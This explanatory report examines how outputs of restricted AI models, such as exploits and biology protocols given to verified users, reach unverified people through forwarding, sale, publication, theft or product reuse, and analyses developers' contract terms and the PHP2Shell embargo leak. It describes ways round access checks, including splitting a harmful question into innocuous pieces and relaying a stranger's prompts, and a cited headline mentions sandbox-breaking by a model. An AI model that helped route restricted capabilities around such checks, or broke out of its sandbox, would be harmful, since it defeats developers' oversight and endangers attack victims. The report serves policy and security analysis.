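# Onward transfer of AI outputs from verified users to unverified recipients

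## What does it mean for a verified user to pass on an AI output?

AI developers reserve some of their models' capabilities, chiefly in cybersecurity and biology, for verified users, who are people or organisations whose identity, and usually purpose, the developer has checked. An access programme gives these users a restricted model, or kinds of help that the developer refuses to others. The check covers whoever uses the model, but not people who later obtain its output, which is anything the model produces, such as text, code, a design or a finding. Onward transfer is the movement of an output from a verified user to someone the developer never checked.

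Suppose a security researcher at a software company applies to such a programme with her real name and job, and the developer approves her. She asks the model to examine some code that her company's product depends on. The model finds a vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker could use) and writes an exploit (code that uses the flaw) to show that it is real. She emails the exploit to a colleague who looks after the product. Nobody has lied or broken into anything, and the email is probably the fastest way to get the flaw fixed. But the colleague never applied to the programme, and a working exploit is now in his mailbox, out of the developer's sight and available to anyone who gets in.

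### Why developers check the user

The wording of a request often doesn't show whether answering it is safe. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes this problem in cybersecurity, where the capabilities that let a security team find and fix a flaw also help an attacker exploit it. For biology, *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher has good reason to ask it, and so does someone who wants to alter a virus so that antibodies miss it. In this dual-use dilemma, a developer who looks only at the content has to give both people the same answer, and so will either refuse the researcher (an over-refusal) or help the attacker (an under-refusal).

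Under-refusals matter more than they seem to when each answer is innocuous on its own, because an attacker can split a plainly harmful question into a series of mundane ones and collect the answers. Asking people why they want to know doesn't help much, since anyone can give a false reason. Wybitul proposes getting the missing context from sources that are harder to fake, such as an identity document, an institutional affiliation or a government certificate.

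Under the framework, developers and domain experts sort sensitive knowledge into categories by risk and attach a form of verification to each. In Wybitul's example from pathogen biology, basic knowledge needs no verification, protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR need an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins need a biosafety certification. A classifier checks the model's output against these categories as it is written. If the output falls into a category the user has not qualified for, the system responds with anything from extra logging to refusal. Existing identity services charge under $2 per user, and Wybitul estimates that even a crude system that required verification for every question about pathogens would add friction to only 0.85% of queries.

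Wybitul argues that for requests developers already refuse, verification is a strict improvement, because legitimate users can now get an answer and safety need not suffer if the check deters nearly all adversaries. That seems right for adversaries who apply for verification, but it is much less clear for those who try to get the answer from someone else. Under a blanket refusal, the model never writes the dangerous answer. Under verification, the answer exists in an honest user's files, and someone who could never pass the check may get it from there. Wybitul's discussion of limitations covers surveillance, classifier errors and researchers whose countries do not issue the right certificates, but not what a verified user does with the answer afterwards.

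Computer security distinguishes access control, which governs who may read something, from flow control, which governs where its content may go after someone has read it. Wybitul's framework deals only with access control, as does a more technical proposal from the following year, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026). Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues trained language models with small detachable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a niche programming language, so that a developer could switch a module off for users who don't need it. Switching it off removes most of the ability itself, and in their tests the removal withstood malicious retraining better than attempts to make a finished model forget. Their largest model has 5 billion parameters, so the method hasn't been shown to work at larger sizes. Even if it worked perfectly at any size, a virology answer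 written with the module on would still be ordinary text, which the user could send to somebody whose own copy of the model has the module off.

### How the programmes work in December 2026

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that by June 2026 leading developers were converging on selective access as a way to sell their most cyber-capable models without opening them to everyone. OpenAI and Anthropic run the programmes most relevant here. OpenAI's Daybreak has a Blue tier and a Red tier. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three tiers, and a separate programme covers the life sciences.

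| Tier | Who may apply | Work it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Individuals, companies, governments | Vulnerability triage, malware analysis, incident response, checking patches |
| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Companies | Advanced security assessments, controlled vulnerability research |
| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, vulnerability triage and validation |
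| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, up to 75 users | Penetration testing (authorised attacks on a client's or one's own systems), exploit development |
| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids |

An applicant to Daybreak describes their organisation and the defensive work they want to do, and supplies any identity information OpenAI requests. OpenAI considers this along with the risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen security more widely. Approval doesn't make the model refuse less until an administrator enables Daybreak for particular users or projects. In OpenAI's coding application, the user also has to turn on a switch that is off by default.

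How much less often the models refuse verified users depends heavily on the tier. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models complete requests for things like exploit chains and ways around a login. GPT‑5.6 Sol, the general model at the time, completed 1.5% of them, and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, a specialised model available only to Red users, completed 95.0%. With the newest general models, GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol, Blue users meet the same safeguards as everyone else, and only Red access reduces refusals. GPT‑6 Cyber, introduced in OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* in November as a model trained to find and validate exploitable flaws, requires a further approval on top of Red. So Daybreak's most dangerous outputs mostly come from company accounts, and people in companies forward things to their colleagues.

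Anthropic's main distinction is between two versions of the same underlying model, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations have to apply for Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable's classifiers block penetration testing, exploit generation and most biology research tasks, and an older model answers instead (Pogorelec, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than its predecessor, and Anthropic considers the safeguards as robust as before.

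Users can get past those blocks in cybersecurity by passing the checks in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number, and both describe their work. Red Team applicants must also provide proof of standing, such as a testing accreditation, and attest that they run background checks, use devices the organisation controls and restrict outbound network connections. Anthropic reviews Specialized applications together with the US government. Some of these requirements do protect outputs, because outputs are harder to steal from a well-secured laptop.

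Monitoring follows approval. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos models require Anthropic to keep 30 days of data for safety monitoring by default, though some customers are exempt. This lets the company examine traffic between the user and the model, but not the researcher's email to her colleague.

Neither company presents its check as complete protection. OpenAI concedes on its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that the measures will not prevent all misuse, and it relies on them in combination with its other safeguards. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page listed the risk that someone diverts the capabilities, and whom the work is ultimately for, among the factors in its decisions. Anthropic promised more caution towards organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because of the higher risk that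 they pass capabilities on or repurpose them. It makes this judgement about likely recipients once, at the time of application.

### How an output leaves

The researcher in the example deliberately shared her output with a person she trusted, for a good reason. This is surely the most common route and the hardest to object to. Users can also sell outputs. Someone who collects a bug bounty, a reward that a company pays outsiders for reporting flaws in its products, has sold a finding to the party best placed to fix it. A broker who never says who the final customer is might also pay for the same finding.

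Publication reaches the most people. A conference talk or blog post discloses a flaw deliberately, and a fix to open-source code can reveal one as a side effect, because anyone can compare the old and new versions and work out what was wrong. Security researchers build their reputations by publishing, and Anthropic accepts research and conference talks as evidence that an in-house team deserves Red Team Access. A law, a customer contract or an employer's policy may also require a user who finds a serious flaw to report it to people the developer had no part in selecting.

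Theft and accidents can spread an output without the user deciding to pass it on. An intruder in the colleague's mailbox gets the exploit without ever using the model. A user might accidentally save a file in a public folder or send a message to the wrong list. Both risks depend on how careful the user is and how many copies exist, but not on the user's honesty, which is most of what the developer verified.

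The last route is reuse inside a product, where a business builds the model into something it sells and its customers receive the outputs. Developers encourage this. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes a partner programme that lets approved firms use the restricted models in security products, managed services and customer work. Anthropic also builds a restricted model, Mythos 5.2, into its own product, Claude Security, which scans a customer's code for flaws and suggests patches. Pogorelec notes that Enterprise customers can use Claude Security even if they are outside the Cyber Verification Program. These customers receive the restricted model's findings without being able to prompt it.

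### A liar, a borrowed account and a forwarded file

People who discuss misuse often confuse three ways in which restricted help reaches the wrong person, and a remedy for one may do nothing to prevent another.

Someone could pass verification by setting up a front company and falsely claiming to do defensive work, then use the model for an attack. Because the developer was deceived, the natural remedy is better verification. Anthropic already asks for evidence it can confirm independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

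In access sharing, a verified user lets an unverified person use the model itself, for example by lending a login or connecting the model to a service that strangers can prompt. The user's application was truthful, but someone else is writing the prompts. OpenAI forbids users to share or sell Daybreak access, and since September 2026 it has required individual users to use hardware security keys, which make an account harder to lend. The unverified person's prompts also pass through the developer's systems, so monitoring may detect them.

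When a verified user passes on an output, the application was truthful and the approved person used the model. A stricter identity check would find nothing false, the session record would show approved work, and a hardware key would not stop the user from emailing the output. This failure is milder than access sharing in one respect, because the recipient gets a fixed piece of text or code and cannot ask the model why the code crashes on his machine or how to aim it at a different target. His uplift, meaning how much more he can do with the AI system's help than without it, may be a good deal smaller than the verified user's, though it may not be if the output is a finished exploit that runs as is.

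The line between sharing access and passing on an output is not always clear. If the colleague sends the researcher questions, and she types them in and returns the answers word for word, he has something close to access without logging in. Anthropic's rules for firms that do security work for clients seem to be meant for this sort of case. Under those rules, a client may receive only finished deliverables that the firm's staff have reviewed, never the model's raw output.

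### What the check limits

The check limits who can converse with the model, but the risk depends on everyone the content can reach. It is still useful because it limits the number and kinds of dangerous outputs the model produces, and the developer can expect most of the people who first receive them to have a reason to be careful.

There is also a serious argument that conversation is the right thing to limit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) places the greatest risk in direct access, where a malicious user can try to steer the model towards harm, and treats the risk as much lower when people can receive only specific outputs such as a patch or a security alert. The company uses this reasoning to justify offering products built on Mythos to customers it has not vetted as it vets Mythos users. The reasoning is persuasive for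 patches, since someone who has a patch cannot use it to ask the model how to attack a hospital. But the safety depends on the kind of output and on the product releasing no other kind. A verified user in one of the upper tiers can obtain an exploit, which is also a specific output, and the argument gives no reason to think it would be safe for a stranger to have.

Some harm from AI outputs is recipient-dependent, meaning that its likelihood or size depends on who receives the help. Other harm is existence-dependent, meaning that it follows from the content having been made, whoever receives it first. Checking users works better against recipient-dependent harm.

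### When passing it on is the point

Requiring verified users to keep every output to themselves would defeat the purpose of giving them access, because a software flaw can't be fixed until the people who maintain the software hear about it. OpenAI's own use of GPT‑5.6‑Cyber is an example. OpenAI reports that the model found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and that an attacker could chain them together. In one of them, V8's compiler skipped a safety check when converting values to integers, which could let an attacker read or overwrite memory belonging to other objects. OpenAI's researchers validated the findings and reported them to Google, which fixed the flaw. OpenAI had to share the output outside the company for this to happen, and the process did not require the engineer who opened the report to have passed an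 identity check at OpenAI.

Security people call this coordinated disclosure. It usually comes with an embargo, an agreement to keep a finding among named parties until a set date, normally the release of the fix. Anthropic counts coordinated disclosure that a user does independently as approved use in every tier. Everyone involved is trying to protect the head start, the time between defenders learning of a danger and attackers being able to use it.

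Anthropic said it wanted to provide a head start through Project Glasswing, which from April 2026 gave a small group of organisations that secure critical software access to the company's strongest model. Under the terms announced in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), existing members move to the Specialized Access tier. Six months after the programme began, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the partners had found many vulnerabilities but that cyber risk had not yet fallen far enough. Finding flaws had become easier than confirming that they are real and getting fixes written and installed. This remaining work also involves more people, many of them volunteers on open-source projects with no connection to any access programme. In August, OpenAI was working with partners and open-source developers to disclose and repair over 400 vulnerabilities in a single operating system's kernel, besides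 the V8 flaws. Until a fix is out, anyone who reads a copy of a vulnerability report learns where an unrepaired flaw is.

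## What do access programmes say about sharing outputs?

Developers' contracts mostly don't specify who may receive an output and when, even though defenders have to share findings to get them fixed. OpenAI's terms for cybersecurity users cover in detail who may use the model, but barely address where its answers may go. Anthropic did restrict the sharing of findings in Project Glasswing, but relaxed the restriction less than six weeks after launch.

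These terms restrict different things. Some restrict access, meaning who may log in and write prompts. Others restrict capability, meaning whether the customer may let third parties use the model's abilities without giving them a login. A restriction on output would cover what the customer does with an answer after receiving it.

### The terms OpenAI's customers accept

An organisation that joins OpenAI's programme accepts an addendum to its ordinary contract. In August 2026, OpenAI's Albanian application form, *Kërko akses të besuar për sigurinë kibernetike*, included the full terms in English under the programme's earlier name, Trusted Access for Cyber.

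| Term | What the customer agrees to | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Approved use | Only its own personnel use the programme, for legitimate, defensive and authorised work | Access |
| Credentials | It does not share keys or logins with third parties | Access |
| Capabilities | It does not share or sell access to the capabilities without OpenAI's written consent | Capability |
| Reporting | It tells OpenAI immediately if it suspects unauthorised use of the credentials | Access |
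| Cyber Abuse Policy | It does not use the services to facilitate abuse, such as break-ins or data theft | Access, and output in some cases |
| Indemnity | It pays for third-party claims that arise from using the credentials in breach of the addendum | Access |

The researcher who emailed a working exploit to her colleague has followed all of these rules. Suppose the colleague then forwards it to a supplier, who is a third party but receives only a file and cannot prompt the model. Customers may not share or sell *access* to the capabilities that their credentials unlock, so the wording probably doesn't cover this. One could argue that a working exploit is itself a capability, since it lets its holder do something he couldn't do before, but that stretches the wording.

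The reporting duty has the same limit. The researcher's company must tell OpenAI at once if someone steals her login, but the addendum doesn't require it to report the theft of the exploit from the colleague's mailbox. The exploit may be more useful to a thief than the login, since OpenAI can cancel the login but the exploit works until somebody fixes the flaw.

A customer who honestly obtains an exploit and then loses it has therefore probably not breached the addendum, and without a breach the customer owes no indemnity under it. When the indemnity does apply, it is severe, because the ordinary contract's liability limits don't cover it and OpenAI exempts only government bodies that the law prevents from agreeing to it.

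OpenAI may suspend a customer without a refund, or attach new conditions to continued use, whenever it considers this necessary for the safety of its services or its business. It could use this power to punish a careless leak or to impose a rule about sharing on a particular customer. But customers can't follow such a rule until OpenAI writes it, and suspending an account does nothing about copies that have already been shared.

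### Where responsible disclosure ends and abuse begins

The Cyber Abuse Policy comes closest to covering what happens to an output. OpenAI's *Terms & policies* index listed no separate page for it in mid-November 2026, so customers find it in other documents, where its wording varies.

In the August addendum, OpenAI bans using its services to facilitate a long list of activities, from credential theft to denial-of-service attacks, and bans any help to sanctioned entities or identified malicious actors. It exempts benign work, including vulnerability analysis and responsible disclosure, as long as it doesn't enable real-world harm, target live systems without authorisation or "provide actionable assistance for abuse".

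Disclosing a flaw means passing on an output, so OpenAI evidently considered what customers do with outputs after the conversation when it wrote this exemption. A customer who published a working exploit before the fix came out would have trouble meeting the condition. But a strict reader could say that almost any disclosure fails it, since even a private report to a software maker enables harm if the wrong person reads it. OpenAI can hardly mean that, since its own researchers report flaws to companies such as Google, but the addendum doesn't define responsible disclosure. Customers have to decide for themselves how long to wait, whom to tell, and whether to attach the exploit or only describe the flaw.

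By late November, OpenAI's help page for the programme had a shorter definition of cyber abuse: compromising the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system. This includes dual-use activities carried out with malicious intent or without proper authorisation. Under either version, a user who writes an exploit to give to a criminal is facilitating abuse, but the researcher who emails her colleague is not, even if the exploit later reaches the same criminal. The policy therefore doesn't cover users whose outputs reach an abuser through carelessness or bad luck.

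### Ownership, and the duties that come with it

Under the May 2025 version of OpenAI's general services agreement, the customer owns all output, and OpenAI assigns to the customer any rights it might have had. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI business terms*, an archived copy from August 2026, has the same clause. Owners can normally copy, sell or publish what they own, so this clause, taken alone, gives customers broad freedom to share outputs.

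Although customers own their output, the same agreement prohibits them from using it in ways that break the law or OpenAI's policies. A customer who runs an exploit against a stranger's server is in breach even if the model wrote the exploit months earlier and had no part in the attack. The restriction binds only the customer and those who use the service through the customer's account or applications. The supplier with the forwarded file hasn't agreed to it, and since the agreement also excludes any rights for third parties, a hospital that he attacked couldn't sue anyone under the contract.

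The confidentiality clause mostly restricts OpenAI rather than the customer. It counts the customer's content as confidential information, so OpenAI has to keep the researcher's exploit secret, while she may do as she likes with it. OpenAI can disclose confidential content where the law requires. After suspending or terminating a customer's access, it can also share information about abusive content where reasonably necessary to protect someone from harm.

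The general agreement gives customers a better, financial reason to be careful. They have to cover OpenAI's costs from any third-party lawsuit related to their content, and the usual liability cap of a year's fees doesn't apply to indemnities. As worded, this would include a lawsuit by the victim of a leaked exploit, even if the customer had followed every rule, so the general agreement covers more here than the special addendum. It is still a weak deterrent, because the victim would have to find out that the exploit came from an OpenAI model and then choose to sue OpenAI.

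The agreement also incorporates OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy*, whose conditions for publication are written for works such as books and short stories. The author must put their name to the work, make the AI's role impossible to miss and avoid harmful topics. A strict reader might apply the last condition to an exploit, but the policy's examples are things like spam and hateful content.

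One of OpenAI's rules still applies after a customer shares an output with someone else. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit customers from using outputs to train models meant as substitutes for OpenAI's own. Customers may not do this for another party, through someone acting for them, or by supplying outputs they first obtained for a different purpose. They are responsible even if somebody else trains the resulting model. OpenAI's stated reason is that training on its outputs can transfer capabilities without the accompanying safeguards.

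That reason applies at least as well to an exploit, which also gives its holder an ability without the safeguards, yet customers have no comparable duty when they supply one to a third party. The obvious explanation is commercial, since the training rule protects OpenAI from competitors. A more charitable explanation is that an equally broad rule for exploits would stop people from sharing details of software flaws in an emergency, when hardly anyone needs to share training data for a rival model.

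### Serving customers

OpenAI's rules on commercial use are stricter. Customers may not resell Daybreak, embed it in a product, or proxy it by passing other people's requests through their own accounts. A company whose OpenAI account already serves the public must use Daybreak only for internal projects. These rules make sense as restrictions on capability, because anyone who can send requests through a verified account has in effect bypassed verification.

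OpenAI also excludes "customer-facing workflows", a vaguer phrase. Suppose a security consultant uses the model to test a client's network, which OpenAI allows if the client has explicitly authorised it, and then gives the client a report containing the model's findings. If that counts as a customer-facing workflow, OpenAI has restricted the output after all. But the phrase might cover only workflows in which the client's own requests reach the model, in which case the consultant is free to deliver her report. OpenAI doesn't say on its help page which reading is correct, and directs firms with external customers to its partner programme.

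OpenAI offers partners two arrangements for delivering outputs to customers. In a product integration, the partner builds approved capabilities into its software and customers see "curated outputs". In a managed service, the partner's trained staff operate the model and customers receive the outcome. Neither arrangement gives customers access to the model. OpenAI expects partners to agree the boundaries of each engagement with the customer and to review findings before anyone acts on them.

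Anthropic has a similar rule for security firms, which may give clients reviewed deliverables but never raw output. Both companies regulate the form in which users share outputs. This offers some protection, because a reviewer can remove the exploit from a report and keep the description of the flaw and its repair. But neither company has a public rule on whether clients can pass on what they receive, and a client may well send a security report to its insurer or its own suppliers.

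Government users face the strictest limits. OpenAI's extra terms for them rule out general corporate security, commercial product development and "downstream third-party use", and contractors may use the programme only for the approved government work. A contractor checking a ministry's network might discover a flaw in a router that thousands of companies also own. Telling the manufacturer would help all of them, but it would also be, in a sense, downstream third-party use. OpenAI presumably means use of the model and would want the router fixed, but a cautious lawyer might advise the contractor not to report the flaw until someone confirmed that reading.

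### The life science programme

The public terms are much less detailed in biology. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open to selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI reviews their biosafety and security controls and their intended use, then lets its models give them more detailed answers in dual-use areas. The usage policies still apply, and OpenAI monitors for abuse. The programme's public page has no rule allowing or forbidding users to share outputs.

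These institutions have service agreements, so the ordinary clause presumably gives them ownership of the output. A laboratory could then publish a detailed protocol from the model in a paper, subject to the general ban on harmful uses and any further terms in its private contract. Security researchers generally agree that responsible disclosure means notifying the vendor and waiting for a fix. That approach would not work for a protocol for altering a virus, because there is no vendor to notify and no fix that would make the protocol safe to publish.

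OpenAI keeps one safeguard that directly limits onward transfer. Even for approved institutions, its models still block outputs associated with weaponisation or other acute risks, so institutions can't pass those outputs on. The block also applies to the institutions' own researchers, so OpenAI in effect doesn't rely on verification for the most dangerous material.

### Project Glasswing's confidentiality rules

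Project Glasswing is the best evidence of what happens when a developer restricts the sharing of findings. Anthropic launched the project on 7 April 2026 with eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and gave over 40 other organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. Anthropic wrote in the announcement that partners would share information and best practices with each other "to the extent they're able", and promised to publish its own report within 90 days.

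Anthropic had already used the model to find thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities. It published technical details for some that vendors had fixed, including a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. For many of the others, it published only a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text of the finding. Nobody can practically recover the text from the hash, but once a fix is out and Anthropic releases the details, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had the finding in April.

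Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Allows Glasswing Partners to Share Mythos-Based Findings* reported that Anthropic had previously barred Project Glasswing partners from sharing the results of their work. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reported that findings went to Anthropic but not to defenders outside the programme.

An Anthropic spokesperson disputed part of this account, telling Reuters that there had never been a specific Glasswing non-disclosure agreement (Babu, *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*, 2026). The spokesperson said that partners had asked for confidentiality and Anthropic had included it in their contracts. The partners wanted assurances before they shared sensitive findings, and they worried that attackers would target them.

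This is believable. A company that lets a powerful model search its code gets a list of its own unrepaired flaws, and it would want everyone else who sees the list to keep it secret. But this doesn't fully explain the restriction, because a partner could have had that protection and still been free to reveal its own findings. Perhaps the clauses bound everyone equally because so many findings concerned software that several partners used, such as the Linux kernel. It is hard to be sure, because none of these reports quotes the contracts.

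Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, criticised the arrangement. He wrote to Anthropic that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent cyber risks, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Loosening the Secrecy Around Claude Mythos*.

In the week before 18 May, Anthropic began telling partners that they could generally reveal their involvement and share findings, best practices, tools or code at their own discretion. Babu lists the permitted recipients as including security teams at other companies, regulators, open-source maintainers, the media and the public. The only condition is that partners follow responsible-disclosure norms. On the day the news came out, the security chief of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, published a post about what his team had learned from the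 model. According to Gizmodo, he promised customers further findings and invited other teams to compare notes.

### Was "discretion" an improvement?

The case for loosening the rules is that organisations use the same software and so have the same flaws. If a bank inside Glasswing finds a flaw in a program that every bank runs, keeping it secret leaves the other banks exposed to attack. Jacob Warner of the IT firm Xcape told Security Boulevard that "hoarding those findings among an elite tier of tech firms" had created an untenable imbalance. Phil Wylie of Suzu Labs similarly thinks threat intelligence has limited value when each organisation keeps its own to itself.

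Lydia Zhang, the president of Ridge Security Technology, was more sceptical. She asked how outsiders could tell which organisations have the same vulnerability, and objected that no law, regulation or industry convention establishes what a partner's discretion should be based on. She also suspected that Anthropic was reacting to OpenAI, which had just launched Daybreak on more open terms. The timing is about equally consistent with her suspicion and with Anthropic's explanation that the programme had matured.

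Zhang's objection about standards seems too strong for the simplest case and about right for the rest. When a partner finds a flaw in somebody else's product, it can follow the established convention of coordinated disclosure. The Next Web interprets the responsible-disclosure condition this way, with reasonable time for patching and limits on detail that an attacker could use. But the convention offers little help in deciding which other companies to tell before the fix is ready. Telling another company early helps protect it but also increases the risk that the finding will leak.

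It offers even less help with tools and code, which Anthropic also allowed partners to share. If a partner has used the model to build a program that searches for a whole class of flaws, there is no single software maker to notify and no date after which the program becomes harmless. Two partners could both follow the norms in good faith, and one might publish such a program while the other kept it private.

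Even supporters of the change expected difficulties. Wylie wanted safeguards so that nobody could turn the research into attacks before organisations had patched. Warner predicted more complex AI-generated reports than teams could sort by hand, and advised companies to require machine-readable proofs of concept, meaning code that demonstrates a flaw automatically. These would make reports much quicker to check, but more reports would then include something close to a working exploit, which a careful discloser would prefer to leave out.

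Loosening the rules didn't satisfy critics who object to the selection of partners itself. The Next Web notes that 40 to 50 organisations still see findings before everybody else, and argues that the new rules expand this asymmetry. Partners, who previously told outsiders nothing, can now choose what to tell them and when, so a company with no contacts in the programme may be among the last to know. Sharing is better than silence because it gets warnings to some of the people who need them, but each partner now makes decisions about recipients that Anthropic used to make for all partners.

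### Onward transfer in access proposals

The theory of access control has not solved the problem of onward sharing. In Wybitul's framework, every safeguard operates while the model is producing an answer. The developer can make verification stricter or the classifier more sensitive, but has no safeguard to adjust after delivering the answer.

This gap weakens one of the framework's main safety claims. Wybitul concludes that an attacker would need legitimate credentials instead of clever prompting, because the system also refuses the innocent-looking pieces of a harmful question. But the attacker might not need credentials if other people who have them already have the answers. The attacker could take one piece from a laboratory's shared folder and get another by emailing a researcher elsewhere. Neither the laboratory nor the researcher would see enough of the plan to become suspicious, and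 the developer would see only approved users asking questions they were allowed to ask.

Wybitul proposes identity checks for moderately risky material mainly as a deterrent and as an audit trail for investigations. If an answer leaked, a log linking answers to names might help investigators begin to trace it, as long as the text still resembled what the model had written.

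## What has happened when restricted results were passed around?

The best-documented case is PHP2Shell, a pair of critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind roughly 70% of websites. Security researchers found the flaws in August 2026 through an OpenAI programme, and nearly a hundred companies then worked in secret to release the fix together. The information leaked on 20 October, a day before the patches were released. The leak seems to have come from the people who needed the information to repair PHP, or from someone they told. Nobody appears to have lied to get access to a model or shared a login.

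### From an audit to an embargo

OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme gave open-source projects access to cybersecurity models that the company otherwise restricts, as Krazit explains in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (2026). The security firm Calif began auditing PHP under the programme on 30 July. The PHP Foundation, a nonprofit that pays several of the language's core developers, writes in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) that on 11 August a Calif researcher reported a flaw that let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. OpenAI reported the same root cause that day, and the cloud security firm Wiz and OpenAI later reported more ways to exploit it.

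It is unclear how much of this was the model's work. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that Calif credited another researcher with first discovering the flaw and developing an exploit, so PHP2Shell is probably a joint product of people and models rather than purely a model's output. The difference matters little for onward transfer, because the finding was equally useful to an attacker whoever wrote it up, and a report written entirely by a model would have had to be passed on the same way.

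Volker Dusch, a security engineer who works with the PHP team, explained to Barnes (2026), in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, why information about the vulnerabilities had to reach many organisations. The PHP project publishes source code, but most people install a version packaged by someone else, such as Debian or Red Hat, so each packager needed the fix early. Firewall companies such as Cloudflare needed enough information to block attacks on sites that would patch late. OpenAI and Wiz approached the large cloud hosts where the PHP team had no contacts. These recipients qualified because they distributed or protected PHP, whereas OpenAI applies a different test to people who want to use its models.

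Most of the dates below come from the PHP Foundation and from Daubois' *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (2026). The entries about Chainguard, a company that distributes security-hardened software, follow the account of its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, as reported in Barnes' *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (2026). Amazon's sighting appears in InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).

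| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 July | Calif starts its audit |
| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI report the same root cause |
| 24 August | Wiz reports further ways to attack |
| 18 September | OpenAI reports more |
| 25 September | PHP developers submit a fix for review |
| 16 October | A researcher tells Chainguard that something is coming in PHP, and Chainguard finds the flaw itself that night |
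| 17 October | Chainguard receives the full details; Amazon records an attempt to exploit the flaws |
| 18 October | PHP developers finish the fix |
| 20 October, about 15:00 UTC | The flaws' identifiers start circulating on forums and social media |
| 20 October, about 20:00 UTC | Calif publishes a video of its exploit by mistake, then deletes it |
| 21 October, 07:41 UTC | Chainguard publishes software containing the fix |
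| 21 October, 14:00 UTC | PHP releases the patches |

The embargo therefore lasted ten weeks from the first report to the first leak. Clint Gibler, who leads OpenAI's cyber research team, dates OpenAI's own discovery later. In TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026), he places it in the weeks after Calif's rather than on the same day.

### What got out and what didn't

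The leak began with a post on the forum Hacker News. As Poireault reports in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (2026), the poster listed the CVE identifiers, the industry's catalogue numbers, for two flaws in PHP and rated both at the maximum severity of 10.0. The poster also wrote that the flaws affected versions as far back as PHP 5, that attackers could use them to take over servers, and that they would be disclosed on 22 October. No technical details leaked at that point, according to Constantin (2026) in *A structural failure*, so the post did not reveal where the flaws were or how to exploit them.

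Some of this was wrong. PHP rated the flaws at 9.2 and issued patches only for versions 8.2 to 8.5, although Daubois thinks the underlying problem is older than even the rumours claimed. Poireault also counts the date as an error, since PHP announced its release for 21 October, but Gibler says the group had planned the release for 22 October and moved it because of the leak. The post's author apparently had the right date when writing, which suggests a source who was under the embargo or close to someone who was.

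Much more came out over the next 17 hours. The security firm watchTowr publicly confirmed that the flaws were real, adding that "we were all supposed to wait until Thursday at 11am ET". Calif then posted a video of the exploit working against real targets. Calif deleted it, but copies spread, and the PHP Foundation believes they sped up other people's attempts to build an exploit.

Chainguard's early release was probably the most useful to an attacker, because it contained the fix. Dusch pointed out that people can now turn a patch, even a compiled one, into an exploit much faster than before. Chainguard was an approved recipient, while the least revealing material came from the outsider whose post started the affair.

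The working exploits stayed private. Sanabria, a security analyst writing in the second week, understood that Calif and another auditing firm, Trail of Bits, each had one and had not released it. The exploits that others advertised were mostly worthless. Dusch checked several screenshots from social media and found that the code behind them worked only against a specially modified copy of PHP.

A partial leak can still hurt defenders, because it may not include the instructions they need. For about a day, administrators had to rely on rumours while the official advice was under embargo. Daubois found that the most widely repeated advice protected against only one of the two flaws. None of the write-ups he read mentioned the stopgap that PHP's advisory listed first for the other.

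### Who broke the embargo

The forum poster later said they had not known about any disclosure restriction, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. That is easy to believe, because an embargo binds the people who agree to it, and someone who hears the news as a rumour may not hear about the embargo. Daubois describes the post as citing a reliable source, so at least one person must have passed the information on before it reached the forum. Nobody has publicly identified that person. They may have been careless, or they may have heard it third-hand and also not known about the restriction.

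Calif's video was an accident. The firm was one of the finders and was entitled to have everything in the video, so a stricter check on Calif would not have prevented the accident.

Chainguard knowingly broke the embargo. Lorenc gave three reasons: his company had found the flaw and built an exploit with very little effort, much was already public, and other security vendors had seen exploits in use. He also said that the usual disclosure guidelines permit early release once there is evidence of exploitation, and that Chainguard released the repaired software to everyone, not only its customers.

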